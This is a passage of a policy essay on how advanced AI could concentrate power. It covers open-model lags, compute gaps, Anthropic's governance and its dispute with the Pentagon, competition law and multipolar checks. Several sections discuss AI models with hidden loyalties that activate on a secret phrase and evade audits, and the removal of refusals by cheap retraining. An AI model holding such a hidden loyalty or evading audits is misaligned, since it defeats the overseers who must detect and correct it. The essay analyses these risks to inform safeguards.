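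The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured similar lags. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has broadly held since then. Kimi's weights came out five months after Mythos 5, and the two performed about equally on three simulated networks, although neither completed the hardest one.

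Estimates of how far open models lag depend on the test used. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. A likely reason is that developers train on public questions, deliberately or not, which raises their models' scores without making the models equally good at unfamiliar work. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months for task length, a leader three months ahead can do tasks 1.8 times as long as its follower can, and a leader nine months ahead can do tasks 5.7 times as long.

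These comparisons also leave out the leader's closest rivals, which are mostly other closed developers. In October the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 169 on Epoch AI's general index, and Google's scored 166. The average four-month lag of open models equalled eight points.

### The models that nobody outside can use

All these lags are measured from the day the public could first use the leading model. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in July. The measured lag is three months, but the developer had the capability six months before anyone could download an equivalent. Raschka acknowledges that laboratories may have reached the scores earlier with private models.

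This hidden period varies in length. Google gave partners access to Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and released it to the public only two weeks later, on 13 October, though Google's own staff must have had it before its partners did. A developer might hold a model back much longer if it thinks the model is dangerous, or more valuable kept private.

Followers hold models back too. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, a month before it published the weights. If a leader and a follower each keep their models private for three months, the delays cancel out and the measured lag between them is about right. But the leader's delay still adds to the lag for everyone who depends on published weights. The measurements therefore understate a leading laboratory's lead over the public more reliably than its lead over rivals.

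### A thirteenth of the price

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, which reduces it to about a thirteenth in a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

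The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by 66 per cent a quarter, and the rate slows to 32 per cent after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors arrive. Thompson (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used a different set of prices and found a slower fall, by a factor of five to ten a year. By these estimates, work that costs $1 million today will cost between $77,000 and $200,000 in a year.

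Finishing real work costs more than answering benchmark questions, because companies also pay for failed attempts and for people to check the results. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article added that AI companies have been selling at a loss, so part of the fall in prices may come from investors' subsidies.

As AI gets cheaper, followers can better afford what the leader could do last year, but the leader benefits too. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that the threat from open models is smaller than it looks because leading developers also keep lowering the cost of the same performance. Open models are not always much cheaper to use, either. Artificial Analysis (2026) put the cost of the open model Kimi K3 at $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol.

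### One model, a hundred times the chips

Anyone can download Kimi K3, but few people can run it. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and at one byte each, the weights alone fill the memory of 35 H100 chips. Smaller models eventually catch up with larger ones, though. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less earlier.

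Two governments with the same model could still differ in how many copies they can run. One might have enough compute for a million copies and the other enough for 10,000. This hundredfold gap is realistic, since an actor with the equivalent of 50,000 H100s would have had about a hundredth of Google's compute at the end of 2025.

Suppose two governments have the same AI model, but one can run a million copies of it and the other 10,000. They can answer a doctor's question equally well if it takes only one copy. But if each copy can review 100 people's files in a day, the first government can review 100 million people daily and the second only a million. The first also has an advantage in a race to find a flaw in widely used software. If each copy has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding the flaw on any day, the first government will take 2.4 hours on average and the second ten days, and the first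 will find it before the second 99 per cent of the time.

Extra copies help much less when each step has to wait for the one before. If a fraction *s* of a job can't be split up, *n* copies finish it faster than a single copy by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}$$

When *s* is 0.1, the smaller government finishes 9.99 times as fast as a single copy and the larger one 10.00 times as fast, so a hundredfold advantage in compute makes almost no difference to speed. Drug trials and construction have many steps that extra copies can't speed up.

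In Lazar's terms, open weights spread *power to* more evenly than *power over*. A small hospital or ministry gains abilities it could not have built, and nobody can cut it off if it runs the model on its own computers. But watching or persuading a whole population, or searching the world's software for flaws, takes many copies of the model, which favours actors with more compute. They can also use their extra compute to train a better model than the open one.

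Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the compute produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. If past patterns continue, most of these agents will run in the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

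### Mythos and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), describes Mythos Preview as the first AI model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic did not release it to the public. It gave access to a few customers and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to selected organisations for defensive work. These organisations included Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorgan Chase.

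Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon, so it wanted to give defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them. The partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, though finding a flaw is only the first step towards fixing it.

The length of the defenders' head start depends on which open model counts as equivalent to Mythos Preview. It was about four months if that model is GLM-5.3, which in August scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, against 165 for Mythos Preview. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued in June that open models had already closed the gap, but that was probably premature. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2, released that month, was still "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models"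 at hacking.

Restricting access protected people outside the programme too, because a repair to a phone or browser protects everyone who installs it. But it also let Anthropic decide, by its own criteria, whose systems were important enough to secure first. Partners could fix their products before their competitors had the same chance. A government outside the programme, however urgent its need, could not search its own networks with the best tool available unless an American company agreed. Each partner also gained an ability that its rivals lacked, since a model that finds flaws for repair can be used to plan attacks.

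Even if early access to each model gives an advantage for only four months, the same partners can stay a few months ahead of everyone else by receiving every new model early. Anthropic had Mythos 5 by June, before GLM-5.3 had nearly matched the first version. Restricting access may also lengthen the lag, since outsiders can't train on the answers of a model they can't use.

### Wide release as a check on power

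When a developer releases a model's weights to everyone, people can download the model and run it themselves, and nobody can then withdraw it, raise its price or see what they ask. Mozilla gives the example of farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves on their phones without a signal. Competition from open models limits what developers of closed models can charge. In September 2026 the best open model scored three points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's index and cost 60 per cent as much. Open models also make it harder to maintain exclusive access, one of Forethought's three risk factors for a coup.

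But as AISI points out, users can remove an open model's safeguards and its developer can't recall it after release, so wide access also equips criminals. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

A leader can also study every method and model that its followers publish while revealing nothing of its own, so publication may help the followers catch up with one another more than with the leader. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up", because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert suggests that closed developers could pull further ahead by training continuously on feedback from their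 users, which the publisher of a downloaded model never sees. He thinks the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on ability. Each new open model needs funding, which may run out as training becomes more expensive.

Wide release is therefore a good defence against an actor whose power depends on having a model nobody else has, as long as the actor can't do lasting harm in the several months before others get a similar one. An actor with a hundred times as many chips as its rivals can download the same model and save the cost of training one, so wide release does little to limit its power.

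## Rules that limit those who hold powerful AI

A company or government with far more chips than its rivals keeps that advantage even when everyone has the same models, so limiting its power requires rules about what it may do. Some rules apply inside the company that develops the AI. Others cover who controls the company, which firms it may buy, or how a government may use its products. All of them need someone who can enforce them.

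### Safeguards inside a developer

Forethought identifies three risk factors for a coup: AI loyal to a single leader, AI with hidden loyalties and exclusive access to powerful AI. It recommends safeguards against each, and developers have partly adopted some of these safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it would stop | Who could switch it off | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by two or more people | One insider secretly copying or misusing a model | Executives who control the approval system | Since 2025 Anthropic has required two people to authorise access to model weights, but this doesn't cover what staff ask a model to do |
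| Logs of use | Secret use, by leaving evidence | Whoever administers the logs | Large developers log customers' use to catch misuse, but outsiders rarely see the records |
| Independent audits | A model that secretly serves someone | The developer, by limiting auditors' access | Anthropic publishes its own tests for hidden goals, which are not independent |
| Training models to refuse | Use of AI in an unlawful seizure of power | Anyone able to retrain the model | Anthropic has adopted it for its general-access models |

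Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its models to behave. It forbids them to help anyone seize illegitimate control of a society, even if Anthropic asks them to. But it does not fully cover some of the company's models for specialised uses. Retraining can also remove a model's refusals. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by retraining it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

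Training a model to refuse harmful requests protects people only if the developer also controls who can retrain it, because retraining can remove the refusals. Forethought wants security strong enough to stop even senior executives from using versions of a model that lack safeguards. Requiring a second person to approve access would not achieve this if the chief executive could dismiss that person for saying no. The chief executive could also have logs altered or deleted unless someone outside their control held a copy.

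Audits can have difficulty finding a hidden loyalty, because a model that has one might behave normally until it receives a secret signal. If the signal were a five-word phrase made from 10,000 common words, there would be 10,000<sup>5</sup>, or 10<sup>20</sup>, possible phrases, and an auditor who tried a million every second would need about three million years to test them all. Forethought therefore recommends that auditors also examine the training data and the code used to train the model.

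In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Even a thorough audit of one model may not be enough, since a model with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to a successor it helped build. Auditors would need to check the AI systems that the developer uses for research as well as the ones it sells.

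### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Executives could switch off most of these safeguards, so it matters who can dismiss the executives. At Anthropic, that depends on two special shares that carry no right to profits. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one of them. The trust is meant to be independent, with no financial stake in Anthropic, and its share lets it elect and remove most of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on matters that go to shareholders generally.

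The ordinary shares together carry the remaining 49.9 per cent of the votes, so the founders can win any general vote even if every other shareholder opposes them. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), that vote elects three of the seven directors and the trust elects the other four.

Anthropic's founders have to act as a group. If most of them can't agree, their votes are cast in the same proportions as the public's (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Four founders can therefore control the group's votes today, and two could if only three remained. The arrangement ends once fewer than three have remained for 90 days. Lichtenberg reports that the founders together own about a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stake, which would not reduce the founders' voting power.

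Delaware's ordinary company law requires both the board and the shareholders to approve a sale. Together, these rules divide power as follows.

| Decision | The trust | The founders' share |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing directors | Elects four of seven | Elects the other three |
| Dismissing the chief executive | Can bring this about if its four directors agree | Cannot stop those four |
| Selling the company | Its directors can block a sale | Can block a sale |
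| Releasing a model or accepting a customer | No direct say | No direct say |

The trust is weaker than the table suggests. According to the filing, it has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). It can act only by choosing directors and giving advice, and it has to know what the company is doing to do either well. Under the charter in force before the sale, Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*).

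The trust can also lose its majority on the board. When loops wrote in October, one of the trust's four seats was vacant, which left three directors on each side and let the chief executive break ties. Zinner adds that filling one of the four seats requires additional approval, so the trust may be unable to appoint a majority of the board by itself.

Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees have their own class of shares that carries votes only on limited matters. In *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), Business Standard described the planned shares as tie-breakers on some issues.

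Employees can influence who runs a company even without votes. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days the board agreed to take him back. A trust that removed a popular founder might face the same resistance.

Anthropic's structure makes it difficult for any one person to control the company, but it gives outsiders little control over the people who run it. The trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic is also a *public benefit corporation*, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. But under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, not the people the AI affects.

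### What competition law can reach

Competition law limits a company from outside. Under *merger control*, authorities can block one firm from buying another if the deal would substantially reduce competition. Merger control does little to limit a company that grows by building its own data centres, as Google has. AI companies can also form close ties without merging. Zinner reports that Amazon holds 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 per cent, all in shares without ordinary voting rights. Britain's competition authority examined both partnerships in 2024 and decided that neither qualified for a merger investigation.

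A company that owns a non-voting stake in a competitor still has a reason to care about that competitor's profits, and suppliers can have influence through contracts. Anthropic's suppliers have rights over when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner points out that having these rights doesn't show any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

Governments can also require *separation*, which stops the owner of essential infrastructure from competing with the businesses that rely on it. In 1984 the American telephone company AT&T had to give up its local networks, which rival long-distance companies needed to reach their customers. *After the AI Crash* (2026) proposes a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. One version would bar cloud companies from developing AI models.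 A harmful project that needed both a cloud service and an AI model would then require the agreement of two owners.

However, separating a company's businesses can also reduce competition. Google's own processors are the most successful alternative to Nvidia's, and Google could afford to develop them partly because it had so many uses for them. Separating its businesses ten years ago might have left the chip market more concentrated, and it would not have reduced the total compute of the cloud company that remained.

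*Access duties* don't change who owns infrastructure, but they require the owner to serve competitors on fair terms. The EU's Digital Markets Act, for example, makes the largest platforms let other companies' products work with their operating systems. *Portability* rules help customers leave. Under the EU's Data Act, cloud companies must normally complete a customer's move to another provider within 30 days, and from January 2027 they can't charge for it. Portability rules address the main weakness of competition between platforms, which is that rivals can restrain each other only if customers can switch. Access duties are harder to enforce, because a regulator has to decide what price is fair and notice when the owner gives competitors worse service.

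Marciniak (2026) argues in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that competition enforcement is necessary but insufficient, partly because several competing models may depend on the same cloud or chip supplier. In Marciniak's account, a company's private rules threaten people's rights most when people need the service, can't easily replace it, and can't see how the company makes decisions, and when nobody can effectively review those decisions. A company could meet all four conditions without breaking competition law.

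Competition law mostly cannot reach foreign suppliers. Authorities can fine a foreign company that fixes prices in their market, but a company can generally hold a monopoly legally if nobody else can make its product, as is the case with ASML's most advanced machines. If a foreign government is behind the restriction, even a fine may be impossible. In 2013 American buyers won a judgment of about $147 million against Chinese vitamin C makers for fixing prices. The companies said that Chinese law had required them to do it, and in 2021 an appeals court ordered the case dismissed out of respect for that law. A government that limits gallium exports through its own licences is even harder to challenge, because there may be no company to sue.

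### Treating compute like a bank

Since October 2026, Greg Jensen, an investment chief at the hedge fund Bridgewater, and his colleagues have promoted closer oversight of any company that controls more than roughly 5 per cent of American or global AI compute. *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax”* (2026) compares this to the extra supervision of banks whose failure could damage the whole financial system. Under the proposal, regulators would also regularly interview staff at AI laboratories about safety risks. *算力已成不可或缺的基础资源，桥水：应对AI算力巨头进行监管* (杨), a Chinese report on an interview with Jensen, adds that he was open to capping how much compute one company may hold.

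The effect would depend on whether regulators counted the compute a company owned or the compute it used. By Epoch AI's estimates, 5 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025 was about 1 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI and Anthropic each used more than that, but both rented nearly all of it. A rule based on ownership would therefore cover the companies they rented from but miss two of the leading developers.

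A cap on ownership would limit concentration more than supervision would. If no company could own more than 5 per cent, there would be at least 20 owners, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index could not exceed 20 × 5² = 500. Google's share of about a quarter contributes roughly 625 by itself. But an American cap would not bind China, and a company might evade it by splitting itself into several firms with the same investors.

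The comparison with banks is only partly helpful. Regulators make large banks hold extra capital so that their losses won't bring down others, whereas a company with too much compute is most dangerous when it succeeds. The practice of keeping inspectors inside the company to see its records and question its staff would carry over. Thresholds can also miss important firms. A contributor to Tech Policy Press pointed out that the American government had to rescue the depositors of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, although the bank was not on any list of systemically important institutions.

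Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body in which independent experts would review AI models under federal oversight. Claims Journal (2026) reports that he compared it to Finra, which regulates American brokerage firms. According to Bloomberg's sources, cited in Fortune (2026), the Trump administration was considering a similar body under the Securities and Exchange Commission in July 2026. Industry money could pay for experts whom a government agency couldn't afford, but a regulator funded by a few companies may hesitate to upset them.

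A financial crash would test any of these rules. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that an AI crash like the railway crashes could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the panic of 1893, railways with about a quarter of America's track went bankrupt. Bankers led by J. P. Morgan combined many of them, and by 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the country's track.

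Suppose five AI companies each have 20 per cent of a market, which gives a concentration index of 2,000. If two fail and one survivor buys both, the shares become 60, 20 and 20 per cent, and the index rises to 4,400. Merger control is weakest in this situation, because authorities may let a dominant firm buy a failing rival if the rival would otherwise close and no better buyer exists.

An AI bust would put large sums at risk, since Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $700 billion in 2026, according to West's (2026) testimony to the US Senate's banking committee. But it would not necessarily ruin the leading developers. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sale. That would cover the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the 12 months after September 2026, but not its commitments over a longer period, which come to about $900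 billion. Smaller firms that borrowed to build data centres would probably fail first.

Governments could be better buyers of failed AI companies' assets than the largest companies would be. *After the AI Crash* proposes turning abandoned data centres into a public cloud. New Consensus would turn failed AI providers into public research utilities, partly so that monopolists couldn't buy their technology cheaply. Either plan would preserve an alternative to the largest companies, but would give the state control of more compute.

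### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

Supervising AI companies gives officials power that they can misuse. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) describes an interview in which Altman warned that people frightened of AI escaping human control might give up too much liberty for safety. His company would benefit from lighter regulation, but his concern is reasonable. Forethought wants limits on governments too. It argues that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and that legislatures should have enough technical expertise to oversee how officials use it.

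Forethought also recommends that armed forces buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one company's model can't spread through the whole military. This protects the state from its suppliers, but also makes a supplier that refuses an order easier to replace. Both effects matter in the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense.

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic did not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree. Anthropic refused, and on the day of the deadline President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company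 a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage military systems. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said its contract contained similar limits on surveillance and weapons.

*Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* notes that Hegseth used two supply-chain laws against Anthropic. The company therefore challenged him in two courts. In March, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) described the dispute as still unresolved in June. In September, AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) listed a federal court fight among the open questions about Anthropic's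 share sale.

The courts restrained the government only provisionally and in part. Anthropic won temporary protection from one set of measures within a month, but the litigation was still unresolved more than six months after Hegseth's deadline. A smaller company might not have survived that long if its customers had feared losing their own government contracts. The March order concerned only how the government treated Anthropic. It did not require the department to buy from the company or accept its limits, and the department had another supplier from the first day. If Congress wrote limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, they would apply whichever company supplied the AI.

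It is fair to ask why a private company should decide what an elected government may do with a lawful product, and Ukraine's experience with Starlink shows how much harm such a decision could cause. But a supplier that states its limits before signing a contract leaves the customer free to go elsewhere. Ukraine could not do that when its drones lost their connection in flight. Anthropic had much less power over the department, because its refusal could not have stopped the department from doing anything a competitor would help with.

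### When nobody can enforce the rules

All these rules were designed for a world in which somebody can punish those who break them. James Madison warned in 1788 that "parchment barriers" would not restrain a branch of government that had become too strong. The same reasoning applies to an AI company. If breaking a rule would gain it *G*, the penalty is *F*, and the chance of having to pay is *p*, it has a financial reason to obey only if

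$$pF > G$$

If a company would gain $10 billion by breaking a rule and the penalty is $40 billion, it will obey as long as the chance of paying the penalty is above 25 per cent. A growing lead in AI makes the company less likely to obey, because it has more to gain from breaking the rule and becomes harder to punish as courts, regulators and armies come to depend on its services.

A leader may be able to remove limits on their power without breaking the rules. In March 1933 the German parliament used the constitution's amendment procedure to let Hitler's government make laws without parliamentary approval. The government had already arrested or driven out the Communist members, and storm troopers surrounded the building during the vote. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes on the way to seizing power.

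Rules can restrain someone who commands more force than the people enforcing them. In July 1974 the US Supreme Court ordered President Richard Nixon to hand over tapes that incriminated him. The court had no soldiers and Nixon was commander-in-chief, but he obeyed, and resigned about two weeks later. The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1997 that clear constitutional limits help people agree on when a ruler has gone too far, so that they resist together instead of waiting for one another. Nixon knew that Congress, his own party and most officials would see defiance as going too far. Rules work this way only while the people who would resist can still make a difference, and replacing soldiers and officials with AI would weaken their ability to do so.

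Forethought replies that a leader can't remove every safeguard alone, because some are controlled by other organisations. For example, a government may oversee a developer, or a supplier may set technical limits on what its customers can do. Forethought also argues that many leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. That seems right about leaders who drift towards a coup, but safeguards offer less protection against a determined, patient one.

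The objection is weakest against rules that stop the imbalance from arising. A cap on compute would do this, and so might a law proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to set a "speed limit" on AI that builds its own successors. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic already runs a 14-day version internally. The company could drop it if a rival started to overtake, whereas a law would hold every developer it covers to the same pace. Such laws are easiest to pass while several companies are nearly level, because each can accept a limit that also binds the others. A company already far ahead would have much more to lose, and more money and influence to oppose the law with.

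## How several centres of power can restrain one another

A rule against seizing power needs enforcers whom a would-be ruler can't dismiss, disarm or do without. Supporters of a multipolar world expect rival centres of power to fill this role, since each has its own resources and would lose something if another took over. They also think that when one centre makes a mistake, the others can avoid it, that people who dislike one ruler can move to another, and that no single set of values becomes permanent.

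### Madison's two arguments

James Madison made the classic case that centres of power can restrain one another during the debate over the American constitution. He wrote in *The Federalist 51* (1788) that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". Senators who let a president take over the Senate's powers lose power themselves, so they have a selfish reason to object even if they aren't unusually virtuous. Madison wanted the members of each branch to have little say in appointing the members of the others, and not to depend on the other branches for pay. He thought judges' independence would be "merely nominal" if the legislature could cut their salaries.

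Madison thought a balance of power had to be designed deliberately. He expected the legislature to dominate the other branches, so he wanted to split it into two houses, chosen in different ways, and to strengthen the president.

Madison argued in *The Federalist 10* (1787) that it is harder for citizens to combine to oppress others in a larger country. A larger country contains more interests, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for oppression, and its members find it harder to act together if they do. He added that people with dishonourable aims distrust one another more as the number they need grows. Suppose each participant in a plot has an independent 2 per cent chance of giving it away. A plot that needs 100 people then has a 13 per cent chance of staying secret, compared with 90 per cent for a plot that needs five. AI that replaces officers and officials reduces the number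 of people a plot needs, so it weakens this check even if the number of rival centres stays the same.

Madison also expected a large union to keep trouble from spreading, because a leader who stirred up one state could not easily stir up the rest. But the independence of states can also shelter oppression. In the American South it protected slavery, and later segregation, until the federal government intervened.

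Madison was defending a polycentric order, in which the centres of power share a constitution, rather than a merely multipolar one. He said a society in which a stronger faction can readily oppress a weaker one resembles anarchy. His argument therefore applies better to AI companies under one government than to the United States and China, which answer to no common authority.

### What four centres are worth

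Suppose a would-be ruler has to overcome every one of *n* centres. If each fails to resist with probability *q*, and the failures are independent, the risk of domination is

$$P = q^n$$

If one centre of power has a 5 per cent chance of failing, the chance that four such centres all fail is 0.05<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.0006 per cent (one in 160,000). Few other safeguards appear to reduce risk so much with so little effort, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions that the centres fail independently and that one working centre is enough to restrain the others.

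| Assumption | Risk of domination |
|---|---|
| One centre | 5% |
| Four centres, all of which must fail independently | 0.0006% |
| Four centres, but overcoming any two is enough | 1.4% |
| Four centres, with a 1% chance that something disables all of them | 1.0% |
| Four centres, where each one captured helps to capture the next | 0.45% |

In the third row, a ruler needs to capture only half of the centres to overrule the rest. If one centre is so strong that capturing it is enough, the risk returns to 5 per cent, however many small rivals exist. In the last row, the chances of capturing the four centres in turn rise from 5 to 20, 50 and 90 per cent, because the ruler can use the chips, money and staff of each against the next.

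The row with a shared cause uses the formula

$$P = c + (1-c)\,r^n$$

where *c* is the chance that one event disables every centre and *r* is the chance that a centre fails for its own reasons otherwise. With *c* at 1 per cent and *r* at 4 per cent, each centre still fails about 5 per cent of the time, but the risk of domination is 1,600 times as high as with full independence. Adding a fifth or a fiftieth centre can't bring it below 1 per cent. Aircraft designers learned this in 1989, when an engine on a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart and disabled all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems.

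For AI, the shared cause could be a chip supplier that cuts off several developers at once, an investor with influence over all of them, or a fault common to their models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined errors by more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. This is a reason to doubt that four companies' models would refuse an unlawful order independently of one another, although making a mistake on a test is not the same as obeying such an order.

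The calculation also applies only to harms that require a ruler to overcome several centres. For harms that any one actor can cause, such as an engineered pandemic, each extra centre adds risk.

### One ruler or a choice of rulers

In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a different argument, about AI systems that act for themselves. Suppose each new superintelligent system has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others and rules alone, there is a 10 per cent chance that it will be friendly, whereas if a hundred coexist, about ten will be. They think people would probably be safer with many systems, because the friendly ones would take their side and because people could join coalitions, as small states do.

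Whether Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are right depends on how much humanity would benefit if its allies held a tenth of the power. If the benefit rose in proportion to the allies' share, a guaranteed tenth would be worth exactly as much as a 10 per cent chance of all the power. Several centres are better if the first tenth matters most, as it would if it were enough to keep people alive and free. They acknowledge that lasting conflict between the systems could reverse their conclusion. The systems also need to be independent, because if every developer used the same faulty training method, all hundred might turn out hostile.

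Similar reasoning applies to people whose AI obeys them. Someone who can emigrate needs only one decent government that will let them in, whereas under a single world government they would depend on that one being decent. Emigration can also put pressure on a bad ruler. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, and the government built the Berlin Wall largely to stop losing workers. A government with an AI workforce might be glad to see its critics go. Emigration would still protect those who left, but it would do less for those who stayed.

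*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, which funds work on decentralised technology, lists further dangers of a single centre of power. Such a centre might permanently impose values that much of the world rejects, and the most ruthless people would compete to run it. An attacker who broke into it could gain all its power at once. A single organisation would also have fewer people looking for faults in its AI than a field of competitors would. The essay acknowledges that several centres can fail to cooperate and spread dangerous technology, and argues mainly that multipolar futures deserve more attention.

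Its appeal to history is weaker. The essay associates unipolar government with totalitarianism and genocide, but nobody has ever governed the whole world, so its examples must come from dictatorships within single countries. Those dictatorships arose in a world with several great powers. The other powers did not prevent Nazi Germany from forming, though they eventually defeated it.

### Small police departments and large ones

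Research on American cities offers better evidence that independent centres can perform well. In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren used the word "polycentric" for metropolitan areas in which many formally independent authorities provided public services. Reformers wanted to merge these authorities, expecting larger ones to be more efficient. In *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), her published Nobel lecture, Elinor Ostrom recounts how she and her colleagues tested that belief by studying police services.

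In Indianapolis, Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared three small communities that had their own police with similar nearby neighbourhoods served by the city police. They asked residents whether they had been victims of crime, how quickly officers had come and how good the service was, rather than relying on official figures. *Riding in Cars with Boys* credits Ostrom with pioneering this combination of fieldwork and consumer surveys. The small departments did better on most measures. In Chicago, two poor, mostly Black suburbs received service about as good as that in similar city neighbourhoods, although the city spent an estimated 14 times as much on policing those neighbourhoods. Studies in other cities produced similar results.

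A larger study of 80 metropolitan areas found that areas with many police departments handling patrol and other direct services were more efficient. It also found that areas did better with only a few providers of radio communications and crime laboratories.

A chip factory is more like a crime laboratory than a patrol car, because it needs expensive equipment that many users can share. Ostrom's evidence therefore supports having many organisations decide how to use AI more strongly than it supports having many make the chips. The evidence also concerns how well police departments performed, not whether they could stop one another from seizing power.

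Boettke, Lemke and Palagashvili (2015), in *Re-evaluating community policing in a polycentric system*, note that Ostrom's findings lent support to community policing, in which officers work closely with residents. The approach spread widely, but later research suggests that it was generally ineffective. They attribute the failures to strategic behaviour among federal, state and local agencies. If they are right, outside agencies can change the incentives of local police forces even when those forces keep separate names and chiefs.

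### Rival armies

Rulers who fear a coup often create presidential guards, militarised police or militias outside the army's command, a practice known as *counterbalancing*. This is a more direct test of restraint, because these forces exist partly to stop the army from seizing power. In *6+1 Questions* (2021), the political scientist Erica De Bruin explains that she used more than 2,200 sources to compile data on security forces in 110 countries over 50 years.

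In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced the military with rival armed forces. Nearly half of all attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of the book that developed her findings. To find out why counterbalancing helped, she examined 16 attempts, of which 12 had failed. Rival forces could make a plot harder to coordinate because their commanders rarely met, but their willingness to fight the plotters mattered more. A presidential guard has good reason to resist, because officers who take power may disband it.

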